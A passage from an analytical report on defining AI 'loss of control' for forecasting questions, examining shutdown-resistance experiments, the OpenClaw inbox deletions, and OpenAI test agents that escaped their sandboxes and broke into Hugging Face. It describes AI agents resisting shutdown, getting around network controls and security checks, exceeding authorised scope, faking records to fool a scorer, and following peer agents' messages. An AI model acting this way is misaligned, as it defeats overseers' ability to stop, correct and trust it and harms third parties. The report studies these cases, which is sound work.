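One of their scenarios is a problem for the defiance criterion. An AI system refuses a command because obeying it would put the process it runs into a dangerous state. If the grid's operators accidentally order a shutdown that would black out a hospital, and the AI keeps the power on, it has acted against an instruction in pursuit of a goal. A question based on the defiance criterion would resolve YES, even though the AI prevented harm. The refusal is still a control problem, since operators can't rely on a system that decides which commands to follow, but a question writer may not want to count it as a disaster.

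This framework has had less testing than the other one. Barrett and colleagues worked through one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency's AI agents that monitor chats for bomb threats, and examined only a simple arrangement in which people control a system that contains AI. The framework also can't define loss of control by itself, because someone has to choose the safety constraints. Two engineers who chose different limits for the same grid could disagree about whether its operators had lost control.

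Each group defines loss of control according to what it can do about it. Researchers who examine a model before its release don't know where customers will use it, so they look for traits that would be dangerous in many places. People who run a power grid may have bought the model from another company and can't change its motives, but they can install a faster cut-off switch. They also have to prevent blackouts whatever the cause, so a motive-based definition would leave out many of the failures they are responsible for. An engineering definition would include those failures, but many of them don't help researchers judge whether a model is likely to turn against its operators.

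### "Loss of control as defined in..."

A forecasting question that uses an official definition is also subject to limits set elsewhere in the document. The EU Code applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the relevant rules. SB 53 covers only models above its computing threshold. A specialised trading program would fall outside both, even if it bankrupted a stock exchange. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies its computing threshold to developers' duties, but its definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any AI system.

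The EU Code defines loss of control as a risk, and a risk can exist for years without anything happening. A forecasting question should therefore ask whether people will lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model by 2030, and for how long, rather than whether "loss of control as defined in the EU Code" will occur by then.

An official definition of loss of control does not necessarily come with an official ruling on whether an event meets it. Under the EU Code, companies must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. The Code has no separate category for loss of control, so even a complete set of these reports would not include a count of such events. The reports go to the authorities, so a judge who relies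 on public evidence may never see them. The analysis of an incident's root cause can wait until the final report, which is due up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

It is usually safer to copy the relevant words into the question than to refer to the whole text. For a question about defiance, clause F of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which covers subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, is a good start if the question also excludes accidental faults. For a question about runaway accidents, clause D could work if the question also required a specified level of harm and a failed attempt to stop the system. Someone interested in both could follow California's statute and ask about them separately, but would first have to define loss of control, which the statute doesn't do.

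## When an AI system ignores an order to stop

A forecasting question about defiance has to exclude accidental faults, so its judge must be able to tell whether a system was pursuing a goal or made an error. Knight Capital's code was enough to show that its failure was an error, but a large language model can't be checked this way. If it keeps working after being told to stop, it may be pursuing a goal, or it may have misread the order, lost it or never received it.

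### What "goal-directed" can mean

When we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win. On this view, being predictable in this way is roughly all it takes for the program to have the goal of winning.

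*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) explains that another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, took the opposite position. He held that beliefs and desires are real representations inside a system and cause what it does. Two systems could then behave identically even though only one of them had a goal. A judge who agrees with Dennett can work from a record of behaviour, but one who agrees with Fodor would have to examine the inside of the model, which outsiders often can't do.

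Most judges will have only the system's behaviour to go on. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes a passage in which the psychologist William James describes a way to interpret behaviour. Air bubbles blown into a pail of water rise as if they wanted to reach the surface. But if you hold an upside-down jar of water over them, they stay stuck beneath its bottom, although a small detour would free them. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he finds another way to reach her. The test is to block the system's path and see whether it finds a new one.

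Staff at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set up a hacking exercise incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model taking the exercise kept trying to cheat, even from outside the institute's own systems, until it set off a security alert. That behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning a goal. Whether it was also defiance depends on what the model's instructions had forbidden.

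An agent should also stop pursuing a goal at some point. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* cites a 1990 paper by Cohen and Levesque, in which an agent keeps its goal until it achieves the goal or finds it impossible. Knight's router had no such stopping point. A judge could therefore check whether a system that ignores an order to stop still stops when it finishes its task.

One proposed measure of goal-directedness scores a system by how well its behaviour matches what you would predict if it were maximising some quantity. A mouse that keeps moving towards a piece of cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness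 objectively, because the score measures only how well the researcher's description fits the system.

Uncertainty about an agent's goal is less of a problem for a judge than for a scientist. If an agent goes on deleting files after an order to stop, the judge doesn't need to decide whether its goal was to empty the folder, free up space or finish its task, because the order conflicts with all three. But the judge does have to rule out that the agent misunderstood the order and was trying to obey it.

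Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something narrower, which is how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone has given it:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using slightly unreliable measurements. Suppose two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average, careful measuring would let the model reach 17 cm, and it reaches 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. Most of the models, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. The study also included a version of James's test, in which the tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up.

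A high score doesn't show that a model will disobey anyone, since the goal came from the user, though Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for using unsafe means to reach a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that there is no established method of testing for goals, so a judge would have no standard test to use. It combines behaviour with evidence from inside the model, and finds that a model crossing a simple grid has a rough internal map that mostly fits its moves. This approach is much harder to apply to an agent that manages someone's email.

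### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on to the remaining problems.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported early results in which OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs and its codex-mini in 30, compared with nine for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and three for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These runs are weak evidence of defiance, because the models were told to solve the problems and warned that something was about to interrupt them, but were not told to allow the shutdown. A judge could treat the shutdown mechanism itself as a limit, but the case for defiance is much stronger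 when a model disobeys an order.

Palisade also ran versions with such an order. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, its account of the early experiments, gives several wordings. One asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down", even if it had not completed the task. Another replaced "please" with "YOU MUST", and the strictest added that this order should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

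*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of arguments that AI systems will be hard to switch off, gives results from Palisade's later study of 13 models. Without an order to allow the shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% with the strictest wording.

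Other reports of the same research sound more alarming. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate of resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade also varied whether the order appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions to the model. This probably explains the difference. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quoted Palisade's conclusion that clearer wording reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it". A forecasting question about resistance to shutdown would have to specify the order's wording and placement, since Grok 4's rate could be either 2% or 97% depending on them.

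Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, proposed the simpler explanation that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had orders to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Gemini's written reasoning often included the idea that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers rewrote the order to say that allowing the shutdown took priority and that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Thorstad reports that resistance then disappeared in all three models they tested.

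They also made two other changes to the experiment. The next table compares the results with what three explanations would lead us to expect.

| Change to the experiment | The model misunderstood its orders | It was set on finishing its task | It was set on surviving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that the shutdown order comes first and how to obey it | Complies | Complies only if the order outweighs the task | Complies only if the order outweighs survival | Complied |
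| Keep that clear order, but add that a newer model will replace this one | Complies | Complies only if the order outweighs the task | More likely to resist | Complied |
| Ask for the shutdown only after the task is finished | Complies | Complies | Resists, unless the order outweighs survival | Complied |

The results are evidence against a strong drive to survive, and the two teams seem to agree on this. A Palisade researcher later wrote that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But none of the three changes distinguishes a misunderstanding from determination to finish the task. A model might recognise that preventing the shutdown would help it finish, and hold back only when explicitly ordered to.

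The defiance criterion requires a goal, but the goal doesn't have to be survival or originate with the model. An agent that works around a stop order to finish the user's maths problems would count, but one that does so because it interprets the order as part of a puzzle would not. A question writer who wants to count only goals that nobody assigned needs to say so.

Grok 4's behavior is the best evidence of defiance in these experiments. It was told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and it still resisted in two-thirds of runs. The Google DeepMind researchers tested their explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but not on Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

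Thorstad cautions against inferring from this that future systems will resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The models weren't causing any serious harm, the study used only one kind of task, and most of the 13 models gave little reason for concern. These are good reasons for caution, but a forecasting question could still resolve YES, because a single qualifying event is usually enough. Question writers who don't want a maths exercise to count should exclude tests, as California's SB 53 does for deception that a test was designed to provoke. None of the runs meets the runaway criterion, since they did no harm.

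### Newer models

The most recent results are lower. *ShutdownMod* (2026), published in October, inserted shutdown requests into programming sessions with seven models. The agents had explicit instructions to shut down on request and could check a digital signature to confirm a request was genuine. The table shows how often they didn't comply on two standard sets of programming tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
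|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Kimi | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Each of the other four | 1.1% or less | 1.1% or less |
| All seven together | 0.8% | 3.6% |

In a third setting, based on real developers' conversations, the overall rate was 1.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's, because the tasks differ and failing to comply covers more than preventing a shutdown. In some cases an agent used the signature check to confirm that the request was genuine and still didn't comply, so it can't have mistaken the request for an outsider's trick.

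Even if AI systems rarely ignore orders to stop, someone will probably observe one doing so eventually. If an agent ignores 1.4% of stop requests and each request is independent, the chance that it ignores at least one of 100 requests is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%. Whether any AI system will ever ignore a genuine order to stop is therefore hardly worth forecasting.

Another study from 2026 seems to show models pursuing a goal that nobody assigned. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven models to do a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. Fortune (2026) quoted them as saying that, to preserve their peers, the models "defied their instructions", in some cases by deception. If so, the models can't have been doing this to complete the assigned task, because protecting the other model interfered with it.

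An earlier article in Fortune (2026) described a disagreement about how to interpret such experiments. A Google DeepMind team had found that models' scheming to preserve themselves dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of achieving a goal, and said businesses almost never use such language. Song, one of the California researchers, replied that the California team's prompts hadn't used it either. That rules out this language as the cause of the behaviour, but not every other feature of an artificial scenario.

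### The OpenClaw inbox incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an AI agent had been deleting her emails and that she had struggled to stop it. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on her Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

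Her real inbox was much bigger. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent software condenses the earlier part of the conversation, a process called compaction. Yue said that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction, and it began deleting emails without her approval.

Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions repeated commands to stop. She ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduced a message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning the programs running on that computer.

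The reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that it deleted the entire inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. All these accounts rely on what Yue posted.

The first two conditions of the runaway criterion are clearer here than they were at Knight. Yue didn't want the deletions, and her run to the computer was clearly an attempt to halt the system. She knew what to stop but had to reach her computer to do it, whereas Knight's staff didn't know what to switch off. Whether the incident meets the third condition depends on the harm the question specifies. A question about the loss of any user's data would probably resolve YES, but a few hundred deleted emails would fall far short of a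 $1 billion damage threshold.

The defiance criterion is harder to apply because Yue gave two kinds of order. The first, which she never withdrew, was to wait for her approval. If compaction removed this order from the text the agent was working from, the agent broke it without defying it, and we can't infer anything about the agent's goals from the violation.

Yue sent her commands to stop after the deletions had begun, so the lost instruction can't fully explain why those commands failed. The agent might not have received them until it had finished a batch of deletions, or it might have received them and carried on. Only the second would suggest defiance. A log with the time of each message and deletion would help settle which happened. Yue hadn't worked out everything that went wrong. She had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she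 might have missed one.

There is also no report that the agent looked for another way to continue after Yue killed the processes. On the available evidence, the incident is a small runaway accident, and a judge should not count it as defiance. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, calls it a malfunction. But the entry's AI-generated summary also includes the statement that the agent "ignored her commands", which would fit either criterion. A question that excludes negligence might leave the incident out, because Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

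### Evidence of a motive

When Yue later asked the agent about her instruction, it replied "I violated it. You're right to be upset" and promised that it wouldn't happen again. This reply is weak evidence of deliberate disobedience, because Yue had just told the agent what it had done wrong, and a language model can write an apology from that information alone, whatever caused the deletions.

Written reasoning from *before* the act is better evidence. Many models write out plans for their next steps, and a plan to prevent a shutdown to finish some maths problems would support a finding of defiance. But this text may reflect only part of what determines a model's behaviour. In one experiment, models changed their answers because of a hint, often without mentioning it in their reasoning. Visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*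 (2026) found in pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more capable.

People can read too much into behaviour that looks purposeful. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

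Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI think that many claims about scheming similarly rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions and describe models in terms of beliefs and desires without good reason. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and deceived them into solving a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The popular version leaves this out, so a judge who relied on it would wrongly credit GPT-4 with the idea of using TaskRabbit.

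Repeated trials help distinguish a tendency from an accident. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be an honest mistake, but repeated bad calls on important points make us suspect cheating.

Repeated failures to obey shutdown orders need to be compared with failures to obey other orders, because language models make mistakes with all kinds of instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend might waver just as it does over a shutdown. Suppose a model ignores 1% of harmless orders, such as an order to stop using bullet points. If it also ignores 1% of shutdown orders, there is no reason to think it treats shutdown differently. If it ignores 12% of shutdown orders, something about shutdown or the interruption of its task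 probably affects its behavior.

Rerunning a session under controlled variations can show why the agent did not stop. The method in *ShutdownMod* could be adapted to investigate real incidents, because it can insert a shutdown request into a session's recorded history. Someone with the logs of Yue's session could rerun it 100 times with her original instruction and 100 times without it, varying when the commands to stop arrived. If the agent reliably stopped whenever it received a command in time, the delay would be the likely cause. If it often kept deleting emails anyway, the case for defiance would be stronger. The experiment would need the same version of the model, which its developer may have since withdrawn.

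The developer can often run such tests and read logs that nobody else can see, but it also decides what to publish. ZA50, the question about power-seeking behaviour, avoids the problem of motive by relying on the developers' decision to disable the system. An outside investigation is better. One followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in 2026, but a lost inbox is unlikely to prompt one. The AI Incident Database added Yue's case nearly four months after the event, based on a single news article.

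One reply to this caution is that behaviour can matter whatever its cause, which is also the argument for the runaway criterion. An agent that ignores one stop order in 70 is too dangerous to run a chemical plant, even if it has no motives. Summerfield and colleagues similarly accept that a model capable of scheming creates a risk even if it has no tendency to scheme. But they regard this as a different order of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

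A question about defiance should still require strong proof, because it is only worth asking if forecasters can learn something about the system's motive from a YES. But the question has a deadline, so the standard of proof has to be one that people can apply before scientists agree on what a goal is.

A workable compromise is to specify the required evidence in the question. For laboratory tests, the question could require an independent evaluator to report at least 100 runs in which the model had a clear order to allow a shutdown, and to find that it prevented the shutdown significantly more often than it disobeyed a harmless order. For incidents outside the laboratory, it could require a published log that shows the model receiving the order, followed by at least two different attempts to continue after something had blocked it. Yue's case would resolve NO under the second rule unless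 such a log appeared. That rule would also miss an agent that disobeyed and succeeded at its first attempt.

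## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A judge has far more evidence about this incident than about Yue's inbox. Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI let three outside investigators read the agents' written reasoning. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts. Even with this evidence, it isn't obvious how either criterion applies.

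### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to see the most the models could do.

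The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal package server. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. According to METR, the agents' instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used another approach.

Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July some of them reached the internet through the package server. Agents also used the server as a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

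About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got in by using both login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories and some other internal data.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it said that the agents had wanted the test's solutions. But METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, however, and concluded that a scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flag. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to find out how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags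 they had already calculated.

METR's findings about motives are not certain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that it might not have noticed if Sol had misled it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own connection to the break-in only on 20 July, when its staff were investigating an alert about OpenAI's systems, which the agents had also been attacking.

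### An assigned goal, pursued past its limits

The agents clearly had a goal in the sense that the defiance criterion requires, even though OpenAI had assigned it. On 9 July one of them tried to reach the internet and got around a network control that blocked the connection. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that an agent kept working towards its assigned objective after leaving the test environment, and broke into a system tied to the project behind ExploitGym.

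It is harder to say whether the agents broke an instruction or only a limit that OpenAI had assumed they would respect. The explicit rule METR describes was about method, and required the agents to use the specified flaw or fail. A judge could see this as more like a rule of a game than an order, since a footballer who handles the ball concedes a free kick but isn't said to have defied the referee. METR mentions no instruction to leave other companies' servers alone, perhaps because nobody at OpenAI thought the agents would need one.

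The defiance criterion also covers limits such as the sandbox. But a model in a hacking test may interpret a barrier as part of the exercise, much as Gemini often interpreted Palisade's shutdown message as part of a puzzle.

The agents' reasoning is strong evidence against that explanation. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of what the agents understood, and found none in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

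I think these agents meet the defiance criterion because they recognised a limit and went past it to reach a goal. If a question required them to defy an *explicit* instruction, a judge could reasonably answer NO. Question writers who want to include such cases could count any limit that the system's reasoning shows it recognised. That would exclude an agent that left its sandbox without noticing, but also one that hid its reasoning well.

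Some agents also stopped working on the goal that OpenAI had given them. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Other agents urged one of them to end its run early for such an experiment. It agreed, even though it had a very large budget left, reasoning that its own chances were "already near zero". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes another agent's remark that "we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

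Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to help each other, so this behaviour might satisfy even a question that counts only unassigned goals. But OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks, and the agents may have been obeying messages from their peers as instructions, even though their peers were the wrong source for them.

### Who tried to stop the agents?

The runaway criterion requires that the operators tried to stop the system and that the stated harm came first. OpenAI had several chances to intervene, some before the attack on Hugging Face began.

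| Date | What people did | Was it an attempt to stop the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, in which agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. | No |
| 5–7 July | After the agents' activity had crashed the package server, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the server with new protections and resumed testing. | Partly: it removed the agents' access, but they got around the new protections by 8 July |
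| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems. | Yes, but Hugging Face did not operate the agents |
| 19 July | An alert went off at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. | Yes |

OpenAI didn't try to stop the agents while they were inside Hugging Face, because it didn't know they were there. A strict judge would therefore say the break-in fails the runaway criterion, which excludes damage that the operators noticed only afterwards. A more lenient judge could count the rebuilt server as a failed attempt to stop the agents, or accept Hugging Face's efforts in place of OpenAI's. Question writers can settle whether Hugging Face's efforts count by asking whether "anyone", rather than "its operators", tried to stop the system.

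The agents' attack on OpenAI itself fits the criterion better. At 14:43 on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff began stopping the runs almost three hours later. This would probably count if the stated harm were the theft of confidential data and the judge accepted the investigation that followed the alert as part of an attempt to stop the agents.

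The time to halt depends on which event the judge measures from and whose response the judge measures to. OpenAI began stopping the runs almost 12 days after the agents first accessed the internet on 8 July. The lockout came about two days after data first leaked from Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI's response came five and a half hours after its alert.

The attack on Hugging Face ended only partly because the company shut the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why. Activity had therefore fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the rest.

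### "Rogue", accidental or badly contained

News reports described the incident in almost opposite ways. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the idea of a rogue model to OpenAI, although its 21 July announcement does not use the word "rogue". The next day, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) described the hack as inadvertent. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called it an "accidental cyberattack". These descriptions can all be true, since OpenAI didn't intend the attack but its agents planned it step by step.

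OpenAI first said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and its technical report called their actions a by-product of trying to solve the test. The best evidence for this explanation is that agents were more likely to join the message board if they had harder tasks and more time to reason. Training had also rewarded similar tricks. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. A hostile motive isn't needed to explain why agents that had learned to cheat would do so on a test they couldn't pass honestly.

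By August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot". Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) had already connected it to an old prediction by AI safety researchers that powerful AI systems would seek capabilities, such as internet access, to fulfil their goals. The incident supports this prediction particularly well because the agents collected other people's passwords and took over other people's computers just to pass a test. However, OpenAI had asked them to hack something and had removed its usual safeguards, which made such behaviour unusually likely. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the agents attacked systems outside the test less than 1% as often when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for its coding product.

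Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but is likely to obscure important issues, including how poorly OpenAI contained the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the earlier signals, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The company also estimates that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If better monitoring and a decision to stop the run on 27 June could have prevented the attack, a headline about a rogue AI distracts from the people who could have acted.

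Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they then went looking for someone else's passwords. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, Axios reported. Either several leading companies had weak containment, or their models had become good at finding the gaps, or both.

### Two and a half hours in September

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The time to halt was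 roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes, more than three times as long as Knight Capital took.

Knight lost over $460 million in 45 minutes, whereas Stan mentions no damage from the September agent. If "in time" means before a stated harm, OpenAI stopped the agent in time, and would have even if it had taken a week. Yet two and a half hours is not obviously safe, since on 19 July OpenAI's agents needed about that long after the alert to get at the company's stored secrets. The September result depended at least partly on what the agent happened to do with its access, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI could have stopped a more destructive one.

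A question writer who wants to count near misses could judge the response against the operator's own deadline. In August, OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of being paged. If that rule applied to this alert, they were about two hours late. But this standard penalises companies that set strict deadlines and can't be applied to those that set none. A fairer question would set the same limit for every company, such as 30 minutes from the first alert, which is somewhat arbitrary but which a judge can check.

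Unlike Knight's, the September incident involved a shutdown mechanism that failed when it was needed. This would satisfy some stricter versions of "could not halt", although the manual shutdown did work. It also matters whether staff tried for more than two hours to end the run before succeeding, or made no attempt during that time because they believed the automatic stop had worked.

The evidence of defiance is weaker than in July. The agent that reached the internet on 9 July had already been refused, so it had reason to know that the connection was forbidden. An agent that tries an unusual route and finds it open may not know that it is forbidden. A judge would need to see the agent's instructions and reasoning to decide whether it knew.

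### Both incidents under three wordings

The next table applies three wordings from earlier sections to the two incidents. The verdicts are this report's interpretations of the rules and don't come from the people who would settle the questions.

| Wording | Hugging Face break-in | September agent | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, $100 million in 2026 | Probably NO | NO | The incident must directly cause the damage |
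| ZA50, power-seeking behaviour | Probably YES | Arguably YES | The developers must try to disable the system |
| SB 53, loss of control | NO | NO | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53, deception | Unclear | Probably NO | The model must deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and show a greater risk of catastrophe |

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives a dollar figure for the July damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and that work would have to be extraordinarily expensive to reach $100 million. OpenAI may have lost more through its own precautions. It delayed important training runs after the July incident, and after the September one it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. But those losses came from decisions people made afterwards, and the Manifold market counts only damage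 that an incident causes directly.

If the damage had been large enough, the argument over the word "rogue" would have mattered a great deal to the market's traders. Poor design doesn't count, so someone who blames the break-in on a badly built sandbox could argue for NO, while someone who emphasises the agents' persistence could argue for YES.

Nobody was hurt in either incident, so California's loss-of-control clause excludes both. The deception clause is much harder to apply to the July incident. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another, or had altered the result. These were small tests of a technique for fooling the automatic scorer, so a judge would have to decide whether that scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". Agents also reasoned about evading OpenAI's automated security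 checks, which fits the clause better.

The two main accounts seem to conflict on whether the deception worked. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found the fakes in transcripts from OpenAI. They may mean different records, but a judge would need to know which ones OpenAI relies on. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym measures hacking. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and small trials of a way to cheat on a test may not do that.

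ZA50 is easier. Its list includes hacking and getting around a developer's restrictions. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the internal model and moved it to restricted storage. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it almost certainly cost more than $5 million to develop. OpenAI might bring it back, but ZA50 does not require a permanent shutdown.

For the September agent, a judge would have to accept that using a gap in a filter counts as getting around a restriction. OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, but deciding to stop training isn't quite the same as disabling the model.

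Shutting down a research model is weaker evidence of serious trouble than withdrawing a commercial product would have been. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had also run their own code on a Hugging Face server, was still on sale when OpenAI published its technical report in August.

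## How the choice of criterion changes probabilities and dates

The table below applies the criteria to the main cases so far. It counts any automated system, with or without AI, and sets the harm threshold for the runaway criterion at $100 million or 100 deaths. The defiance criterion has no harm threshold.

| Case | Runaway | Defiance | Combined | Earliest date for a YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
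| Flash Crash | Unclear: no single operator had lost control of a single system | NO | Unclear | 6 May 2010, if it counts |
| Knight Capital | YES | NO | YES | 1 August 2012 |
| MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX | YES | NO | YES | 29 October 2018, the first crash |
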